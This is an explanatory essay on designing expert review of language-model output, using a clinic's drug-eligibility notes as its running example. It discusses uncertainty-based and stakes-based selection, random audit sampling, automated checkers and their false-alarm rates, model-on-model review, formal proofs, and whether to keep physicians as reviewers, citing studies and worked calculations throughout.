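
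Lijo also calculates how long a person should check a draft, assuming that each minute of checking has the same chance of finding any remaining error. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, the first five minutes of checking find 63% of errors. The next five find 63% of the rest, which brings the total to 86%. Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and results in 600 minutes of lost time if she doesn't. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts contain an error, under a minute when 1% do, and zero when fewer than 0.85% do.

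In this model, a reviewer who spends the optimal amount of time checking lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the original error rate was 10% or 1%. A more accurate LLM saves her time but doesn't lower this final error rate until its own error rate drops below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find does lower the final error rate, for example by showing the date beside each kidney test result.

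A reviewer who trusts the model too much, believing errors are ten times rarer than they are, saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error and the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when told the true rate.

### An early attempt to check only the doubtful cases

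Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, built one of the first systems in which a person corrects selected parts of a language model's written reasoning. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-3 answers each question five times, with some randomness, and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A program measures how much the five answers disagree and selects the 40% of questions with the most disagreement.
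3. For each selected question, a person reads the most probable chain of reasoning and modifies, adds or deletes single steps.
4. The model answers again from the corrected reasoning.

The measure of disagreement is the *entropy* of the answers,

−Σ *p*ₐ log *p*ₐ,

where *p*ₐ is the share of the five attempts that gave answer *a*, and the sum runs over all the different answers. With natural logarithms, five identical answers score 0, four against one score 0.50, and five different answers score 1.61.

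The corrections were small. In one problem, the model had added three hundreds, eight tens and three ones to get 303, and the person changed the result to 383. In another, it had subtracted a boy's sweets from his oranges, and the person deleted that step. In a third, it had counted the oaks in a park but not subtracted the willows, so the person added that step.

The researchers compared this with plain prompting, which uses one chain of reasoning, and with a majority vote among the five answers. The table shows accuracy on six of their twelve sets of questions.

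| Questions | Plain prompting | Majority vote | Correction | Correction and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| One-equation problems (SingleEq) | 85.0% | 89.2% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| Reworded arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% | 80.1% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 72.3% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 49.2% | 54.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
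| Tracking coin flips | 81.4% | 93.2% | 81.4% | 93.2% |

Cai and colleagues report that on the arithmetic sets, correction alone beat plain prompting by an average of 4.68 points, and correction combined with voting beat it by 6.39. The gains over majority voting, which needs no person, are smaller. On five of the twelve sets, a person's corrections alone did worse than voting. Adding corrections to the vote gained 1.3 to 6.6 points on the arithmetic sets with a legible comparison, about one point on everyday knowledge, and nothing on coin flips.

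Selecting the doubtful questions worked fairly well. On GSM8K, correcting 40% of the questions gained 5.1 points, and correcting all of them would have gained only 7.3. But even full correction would have left more than a third of the answers wrong. By Cai and colleagues' own counts, correcting single steps couldn't fix most of the faulty chains on nine of the twelve sets, although they write that it solves most faulty reasoning. Often the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong formula, so the person would have had to start again.

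People took 14 to 62 seconds to correct one step, depending on the type of question, and 26 to 102 seconds to correct a whole chain. On SingleEq, a person working alone took 60 seconds per problem, cost 12.5 cents and got 93.2% right. Correction combined with voting took 16.8 seconds and got 94.1% right, but cost 50.5 cents, because each GPT-3 answer cost 8 cents and the person earned about the minimum wage. With a physician at $120 an hour, working alone would cost $2.00 and the combined method 88 cents.

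To choose the best mix of human and machine work, they borrowed a standard model from economics. A company buys an amount *h* of human labour and an amount *m* of model output within a fixed budget, and its benefit, or *utility*, is

*u* = *h*^*c* × *m*^*d*.

The exponents *c* and *d* describe how much people and the model, respectively, contribute. The company gets the most benefit if it spends *c*/(*c* + *d*) of its budget on people and the rest on the model. The researchers used five users' satisfaction ratings to estimate *c* as 1.94 and *d* as 2.05, which implies an almost even split.

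The formula is a poor guide for a clinic. It always recommends the same split, even if models become a hundred times cheaper. Because it multiplies its terms, it also assigns zero benefit to a person working without the model, although users in the study rated the person's unaided work highly. It does not account for some errors doing more harm than others. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the tasks were school arithmetic and the model has long been obsolete. The idea of sending the most doubtful cases to a person has lasted much better.

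### Choosing by uncertainty

Review is most efficient when errors concentrate in cases that look doubtful. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a model that answered 62 of 100 questions correctly. The researchers ranked its answers by a confidence score, based largely on how much repeated attempts agreed, and 47 of the 50 most confident answers were right. A reviewer who checked only the other 50 would have seen 35 of the 38 errors.

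Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, prove which selection rule is best when reviewing time is limited. A case should go to the reviewer if the probability that she would change it exceeds a fixed threshold plus an amount that grows with the time needed to review it. A long record must therefore be more likely to be changed than a short one to be selected. The threshold balances the effort wasted on confirming sound answers against the errors left in skipped cases.

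No such rule can find errors that the model makes confidently. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, only about 3% of the wrong answers to GSM8K came from questions on which all five attempts agreed, compared with 56% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Attempts agree by chance more often when there are only two possible answers, but a false fact that the model has learned also produces the same answer every time, whereas slips in arithmetic vary. If a clinic's model has learned the old kidney limit of 30, it may write 30 in all five attempts, and the entropy will be zero.

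Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. They scored detection methods on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A method based on the entropy of the answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore become harder to find this way, although the study covered only trivia and science questions and models that are now old.

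Confidence scores can fail just as badly. An audit in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found a group of 510 answers with an average confidence of 92%, but only about 1% were right. A reviewer who read only low-confidence answers would have missed them. The answers averaged almost exactly 1,024 tokens, which suggests that the model had reached a length limit. Once the researchers knew about this kind of failure, they could identify it almost perfectly from answer length alone.

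### Choosing by stakes

Uncertainty also ignores how much harm an error would do. Suppose one statement has a 20% chance of being false, but an error would cost only $20 to put right. Another has a 1% chance of being false, but an error would cost $10,000. At a 70% catch rate, checking the doubtful statement is worth $2.80 on average, less than the $4 it costs, while checking the other is worth $70. The clinic should check a statement when

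chance that it is false × catch rate × cost of the error > cost of checking.

The consequences of an error can be hard to foresee. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that wrong guidance about paperwork can lead to billing errors or breaches of a clinical trial's rules even when the software makes no diagnoses. For the clinic's drug, an incorrect approval is probably much worse than an incorrect refusal, so approvals deserve more attention, especially when the patient's kidney results are close to the limit or differ from one another.

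Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider how easily the reviewer can repair an error. They rank answers by multiplying the estimated chance of error by repairability and severity, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When there was time to review only 20% of the answers, their ranking found almost the same number of wrong answers as one based on the chance of error alone. However, about 102 of the wrong answers their ranking found could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with 43 for the other ranking.

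Despite the improvement, the new ranking left more harm unreviewed than the simpler one (67% versus 55%) when the researchers weighted errors by severity. Claims that were broader than the evidence counted as serious but hard to repair, and in a breakdown by error type the new ranking skipped all of them. Those are the errors a clinic most needs to catch in a rule that applies to every patient. A physician who can't repair a statement can still reject it, so a clinic should give repairability little weight. The test also used artificial errors and severity scores that the researchers chose.

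### Why some of the checking should be random

A clinic that reviews only doubtful or dangerous cases never learns how many errors it misses in the rest. Saketos and colleagues show how this problem can perpetuate itself. If the system overestimates the accuracy of a type of answer, it stops sending those answers to experts and so never receives the corrections that would lower its estimate. They propose assuming the lowest plausible accuracy for any type of answer that experts have rarely checked, so that the system keeps sending some of those answers until it has enough evidence to estimate their accuracy.

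Checking a random sample of the statements that would otherwise go unreviewed gives an estimate of the errors missed there. Suppose the clinic's model is confident about 900 of 1,000 statements. The physician checks all 100 doubtful ones and finds 20 errors, then checks 50 of the confident ones at random and finds one. That 2% rate suggests about 18 errors among the 900, almost as many as she found among the doubtful ones. The estimate is very rough, since one error in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 11%.

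Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested a more refined version in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They divided answers into bands by the model's confidence, checked a random sample from each band, and weighted each band's accuracy by its share of all answers. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, because they only sort the answers. On one test with images, some models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by almost 60 points.

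Checking the same number of answers in every band gives a worse estimate of accuracy than checking more answers in larger bands, because it puts too many checks on bands with few answers. With 200 checks on GPT-5.5's answers to a set of exam questions, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 points when every band received the same number and by 2.5 points when larger bands received more.

These estimates assume the person checking the sample is always right. A physician who catches half the errors will report half the true rate, so the random sample needs slower, more careful checking than ordinary review, preferably by two people. This is practical for the clinic because the sample is small. Babaeipour and colleagues combined the two approaches when they prepared reference answers for their test. People reviewed both the items that a model had settled with low confidence and a random sample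 of the rest.

Suppose the clinic does the same. Reviewing the seven case statements for all 1,000 patients would cost $28,000 a year. Reviewing the 250 riskiest or most doubtful cases and a random 75 of the other 750 would cost $9,100. If the physicians find no wrong judgments in the random sample, the rate of wrong judgments among the 750 is probably below 4%, which still allows for up to 27 in the 675 unchecked cases. Sampling 300 cases instead of 75 would lower the limit to about 1% and cost another $6,300. For a drug that can seriously harm patients with failing kidneys, the larger sample is probably worth the money.

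## Automated checkers and the limits of expert time

Sampling saves the clinic money by leaving most cases unread. Software could read all of them at little cost. The clinic might then drop the physician's review, or ask her to read only the statements that the software flags. Whether either plan works depends on which defects the software can detect and how often it flags sound statements.

### What each kind of checker can see

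A checker may be a second language model that judges a statement from what it learned in training. It may instead search guidelines or the patient's record and compare the statement with what it finds. Or it may be ordinary code that repeats a calculation or tests a rule.

| Checker | Can detect | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second model without sources | The inference that a kidney function of 42 clears a limit of 45 | The old limit of 30, if both models learned it |
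| Search of guidelines and records | A kidney result that appears in no laboratory report | The outdated 52, if the search finds only last year's report |
| Recalculation or formal test | A filtration rate calculated without a required factor | A correct calculation from the wrong blood test |

These automated checkers all have trouble detecting omissions. Code can check that the notes list the patient's drugs, but only if somebody decided in advance to require that list.

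Even a check that recalculates every formula in a spreadsheet can miss most errors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a test by Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst. After a model edits a spreadsheet, a separate program recalculates every formula, and a small trained model compares the results with the request. On 400 tasks, this check caught about a fifth of the failures, and the system then repaired three-quarters of those, or six tasks. The low catch rate isn't very surprising, because a formula that correctly adds up the wrong column still produces an ordinary number.

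Dastidar saw no case in which a false alarm spoiled a correct spreadsheet. When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparing, it rescued two tasks instead of six. These numbers are very small, and Leni was testing its own product, but the results suggest using a different model as the checker.

### Why most alarms are false

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) collected statements that models had written as the knowledge needed to answer exam questions, such as the definition of standard temperature. GPT-4o checked about 4,000 of them with web search and marked 232 false. People reviewed 100 of the 232 and found that only 33 were false. GPT-4o had flagged others because they left out a detail or were worded ambiguously or slightly loosely, or because it lacked sufficient knowledge of the subject.

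Some of those false alarms might count as real errors in a clinic. An omission that doesn't make an exam fact false could leave out the exception that protects a patient taking a second drug. If the 100 manually reviewed statements were typical, about 77 of the 232 that GPT-4o rejected were false. The share of all false statements that it caught is unknown, because the study didn't manually review any of the thousands it passed.

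Even a more accurate checker would raise mostly false alarms if errors were rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows this for software that looks for fabricated references in scientific papers. Its test mixes real references with altered or invented ones, such as references with swapped authors or a conference that doesn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones. More than half of the references were bad, so about 87% of the model's flags were right.

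In papers submitted to a conference, perhaps 2% of references are bad. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 references, of which 20 are bad and 980 are real. Sonnet would flag about 18 of the bad ones (0.916 × 20) and about 158 of the real ones (0.161 × 980), so only one flag in ten would be right. In general, if a share *q* of items is bad, the catch rate is *c* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of flags that are right is

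*qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

The table applies this to five of the tools.

| Tool | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Bad references flagged, of 20 | Real references flagged, of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 19 | 468 | 4% |
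| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 18 | 688 | 3% |

Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more bad references but also raised its false-alarm rate. It tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it, although every database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases, and sending the remaining doubtful ones to a person. A clinic that keeps records in several systems would need a similar rule, since a patient's allergy may appear in only one of them.

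Automated checkers raise more false alarms when information is new. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers published after its training data ended. Such a checker might well flag a new kidney limit as an error because the guideline had just changed.

Automated checkers can report too many errors even when errors are common. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models turn business questions, such as what would happen to customer losses if complaints fell by half, into short specifications with named fields. Nearly half of the specifications were wrong. Asked whether each specification contained any error, models said yes for 64% and human annotators for 44%. Asked which kinds of error it contained, models reported errors at 3 to 23 times the human rate,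 and their agreement with people was only fair. The models were poor at telling sound specifications from faulty ones, particularly when they had to name the fault.

### What a false alarm costs

The damage depends on who responds to the alarm. Dastidar gives a formula for a system that acts on every alarm automatically. If a share *p* of the steps is right before checking, the share that is right afterwards is

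*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*,

where *r* is the share of caught errors that the system repairs and *b* is the share of false alarms that lead it to spoil a correct step. Checking helps only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*.

Suppose the clinic's 1,000 statements include 30 false ones, and its checker has the same rates as Sonnet had on references. Suppose also that a model rewrites every flagged statement and, like the heart-guideline system described earlier, corrects 38 in 59 of the false ones and introduces errors into 15 in 75 of the correct ones. The model would fix about 18 errors and introduce about 31. These rates come from unrelated tasks, so the totals are only illustrative, but they show how rewriting every flagged statement could make the notes worse even when the checker catches over 90% of errors.

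The same checker becomes useful if a physician decides what to do about each alarm. It flags about 184 of the 1,000 statements, of which 27 or 28 are false. At $4 per statement and a 70% catch rate, she finds about 19 errors for $735, or $38 each. Reading all 1,000 statements would find about two more errors but raise the average cost to the $190 per error calculated earlier. Most alarms are false, but a flagged statement is still five times as likely to be wrong as the average statement.

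The saving shrinks if the alarms change how she reads. About 17 in 20 alarms would be false, and after enough of them she may start to dismiss the rest. She may also trust unflagged statements too much. The calculation assumes that the errors she can recognise are spread evenly between flagged and unflagged statements. If the checker mostly flags mistakes she would have noticed at a glance, it saves her time without making the notes safer.

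### When a second model corrects the text

A second model could correct the first model's work instead of flagging possible errors. Developers usually judge this arrangement by how much it improves on the first model's answer. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) also compares the corrected answer with that of the better of the two models working alone.

When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers to mathematics problems, accuracy was 33.2 percentage points higher than with Llama alone but 6.4 points lower than when Qwen answered the problems itself. The review transferred only some of Qwen's ability to the final answer.

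Zhang and Shrestha had the models in each of 48 pairs review each other's answers on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. Review beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of the 96 arrangements. When the weaker model was the reviewer, its review made the stronger model's answers significantly worse in 22 of 48 arrangements.

Reviewer models often gave up answers they would have got right alone. One problem required counting the prime numbers up to 31. Llama stopped at 29 and counted 10, while Qwen working alone counted 11. As a reviewer, Qwen wrote down the correct upper bound, then copied Llama's list and also answered 10. Across all the questions that only the reviewer got right when working alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. Models that reviewed their own answers kept more than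 90% of the right ones, so the second reading doesn't explain these losses. In several earlier experiments, people similarly deferred to a model's text.

A better use of two models is to have both answer independently and then choose between the answers. Zhang and Shrestha made the choice with a small statistical program that considers each answer's length and probability and whether the two agree. It scored 1.2 points above the stronger model alone, at 1.9 times the cost. Review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as the stronger model and lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points. However, somebody must first supply the program with practice questions and known answers, because simply choosing the answer with the higher probability scored 3.7 points below the stronger model.

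All twelve models were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and extended reasoning was off in nearly every test. They also answered exam-style questions instead of checking single facts against a record. Still, a clinic that has a better model should try having it write the notes before using it to review a weaker model's notes.

### Using people where the machines disagree

Disagreement between two automated systems is a convenient signal to consult a person. Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, tested this on a database of 41 million short statements that software had extracted from computer science papers, such as "natural language processing uses word segmentation". They tried nine ways of adding models, people or both to the existing software that filters out doubtful statements.

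*Precision* is the share of accepted statements that are true, and *recall* is the share of true statements that the system accepts. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). When GPT-4o had to approve every statement that the existing software accepted, precision rose from 75% to 87%. But GPT-4o also rejected many true statements, so recall fell from 79% to 62%, and F1 fell by five points. When an expert settled disagreements between a model and the existing software, F1 rose by five points, and the expert had to judge only about one statement in eight.

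That gain is overstated because, in the main test, the researchers simulated the expert by picking one of three recorded verdicts at random and used the majority of the same three as the right answer. They then recruited four doctoral researchers for a smaller test with new verdicts.

| Who decides | F1, 3,600 statements with simulated experts | F1, 600 statements with new reviewers | Human verdicts in the smaller test |
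|---|---|---|---|
| Existing software | 77% | 75% | 0 |
| GPT-4o approves every addition | 72% | 70% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet decides doubtful statements | 80% | 79% | 0 |
| Person settles disagreements with Claude Sonnet | 82% | 79% | 75 |
| Person approves every addition | 81% | 56% | 300 |

When real reviewers settled disagreements, F1 rose by two to four points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet reached the same 79% without reviewers, while the other two models scored slightly lower on their own. When people had to approve every addition, recall fell to 42% because they rejected many statements that the original three experts had accepted. Tsaneva and colleagues suggest that this difference is partly due to the new reviewers having less experience. Some of the reference answers may also have been wrong, so some of those rejections may have been correct.

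People and models can also divide the work by task. Gathani and colleagues had people identify what was wrong with each faulty specification, then gave a model that diagnosis and examples of how to fix it. This reduced the number of faulty specifications from 578 to 238 out of 1,215. Some repairs changed neighbouring fields that had been correct, which is another reason for the physician to recheck the notes after a correction.

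Simple programs can also do some of the checking. Kim and colleagues first ran a rule-based program that compares each reference with several databases, then sent only the unresolved references to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the two stages together caught 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. If 2% of references were bad, about a third of the flagged references would actually be bad. Because they designed the program alongside the test, they treat these results as the best anyone could expect.

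The clinic could copy this order. Code would compare the kidney result with the latest laboratory report and settle most cases. A model would look for conflicts in the free text, and the physician would read only the cases that neither could settle.

### Formal proof and the statement it proves

Mathematics has unusually strong automated checking. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a *proof assistant* such as Lean, which then tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, nobody has to read it, even if it runs to thousands of lines. People still have to check that the formal theorem and any definitions it relies on match the intended meaning.

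That check can be difficult. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. Dividing one natural number by another drops the remainder. A theorem that looks right may therefore be about a different calculation from the one intended, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 2,000 formal statements that didn't match their originals and sorted the errors into 28 types. Some resemble the defects in the clinic's rules, such as a missing condition or a claim that is too strong.

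They also trained a model to find these errors. It located the faulty part in 75% of test cases and corrected the statement in 73%. Another model had inserted the errors, so errors that arise naturally may be harder to find. Experts who checked the error labels were right 86.2% of the time, so people can use the categories but make some mistakes. Wang and colleagues left two popular collections of formal problems out of their training data because earlier studies had found serious mismatches in them.

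Outside mathematics, a formal test usually guarantees much less. Of the 578 faulty specifications in the business study, 520 passed the program's checks and produced a working display. One display was supposed to show the five most important factors behind a result, but it showed the least important ones because the model had entered −5 instead of 5. Similarly, a proof could establish that the clinic's code never approves the drug for a patient whose recorded kidney function is below 45, but not that 45 is the right limit or that the recorded number came from last week's test. The expert would then have to check the rule and the data, which takes less reading than a full chain of reasoning but still requires medical knowledge.

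### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Expert review is clearly justified when the reviewer knows more than the model, but in medicine that is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 invented medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve answers from the September 2024 models, but answers from two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored higher than those written by doctors. All of these models are now old.

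A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that physicians scored 43.7 with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenAI wrote the test and ran it on its own models, but it deliberately included a large share of difficult conversations, and about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses.

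These scores compare physicians' own answers with models' answers, so they don't show what happens when a physician edits the 59-point answer. She might add a warning that the model missed, or delete a correct one. In the AMIE and Color Health studies, physicians' edits to diagnoses did more harm than good, while their corrections to facts were mostly right.

The invented audit of 1,000 cases described earlier helps explain why the results for diagnoses and facts differ so much. Only the clinician was right in 60 cases, and only the model was right in 80. If she overruled the model whenever they disagreed, 20 more patients would get a wrong diagnosis than if she always accepted its diagnosis. She would improve the results only if the share of the 60 cases in which she overruled it were more than 1.33 times the share of the 80.

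Suppose a better model is wrong in 30 cases instead of 75, and the clinician is still wrong in a fifth of those. She alone is right in 24 cases and the model alone in 89, so the factor rises to 3.7. As the model improves, she has to be more selective about when to overrule it, even though her skill has not changed. She can easily be that selective when she can check the date on a laboratory report, but she may not be when she disputes a diagnosis based on her general impression.

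### Whether to keep the expert

The case for withdrawing experts is strongest where their edits lower accuracy. This review costs money, delays treatment and leaves patients worse off. It also takes physicians away from work that software can't do, such as examining patients. And finding each error costs more as models improve.

Supporters of review often answer that somebody must be accountable. A hospital can ask a physician to explain a prescription, and a patient can complain about her or sue. Accountability is a good reason to put a named person in charge, but it doesn't require her to read every statement. A physician who approves each one in under four seconds takes the blame for errors she had little chance of finding. The clinic could instead make a physician responsible for choosing the model, approving its rules and watching its error rate, and give her the time and authority to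 do it.

Local and recent knowledge gives experts a more practical advantage. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests models on recommendations that have since changed, including new thresholds, narrower patient groups and withdrawn advice. The limit that moved from 30 to 45 is this kind of change. Two physicians judged 300 of the answers to check the automated grading. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests 28 models against current Australian clinical policy. In October 2026, three months after the first version, its developers had to correct the answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. Until then, the test could have marked an up-to-date answer as wrong.

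A clinic can solve part of this problem by giving the model the current guideline. Someone still has to notice that the guideline has changed and work out what it means locally, but that is mostly work on reusable rules, so it doesn't justify having a physician read every patient's notes. A better reason to have a physician read them is that some facts aren't in any document. If a patient has just told the nurse that he stopped taking a second drug, a search of last month's record won't find it.

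The remaining argument for expert review is that people and models make different errors. That difference is valuable, but a second model can also make different errors from the first. In Zhang and Shrestha's pairs, the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly was 7.5 percentage points higher than the stronger model's share alone. A physician is worth her higher cost only if she catches errors that a second model misses. The clinic can check this by running the audit of shared errors twice, once with a physician and once with another model, neither of which sees the first model's notes.

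The clinic could learn more from a direct trial that randomly assigned patients either to full review or to a system in which a physician sees only the conflicts that software finds. A separate panel would then judge the final decisions. If full review lowered the share of wrong decisions from 8% to 6%, the trial would need about 2,550 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The clinic sees 1,000 patients a year, so it would have to run the trial jointly with several others, and the model would probably change before they finished.
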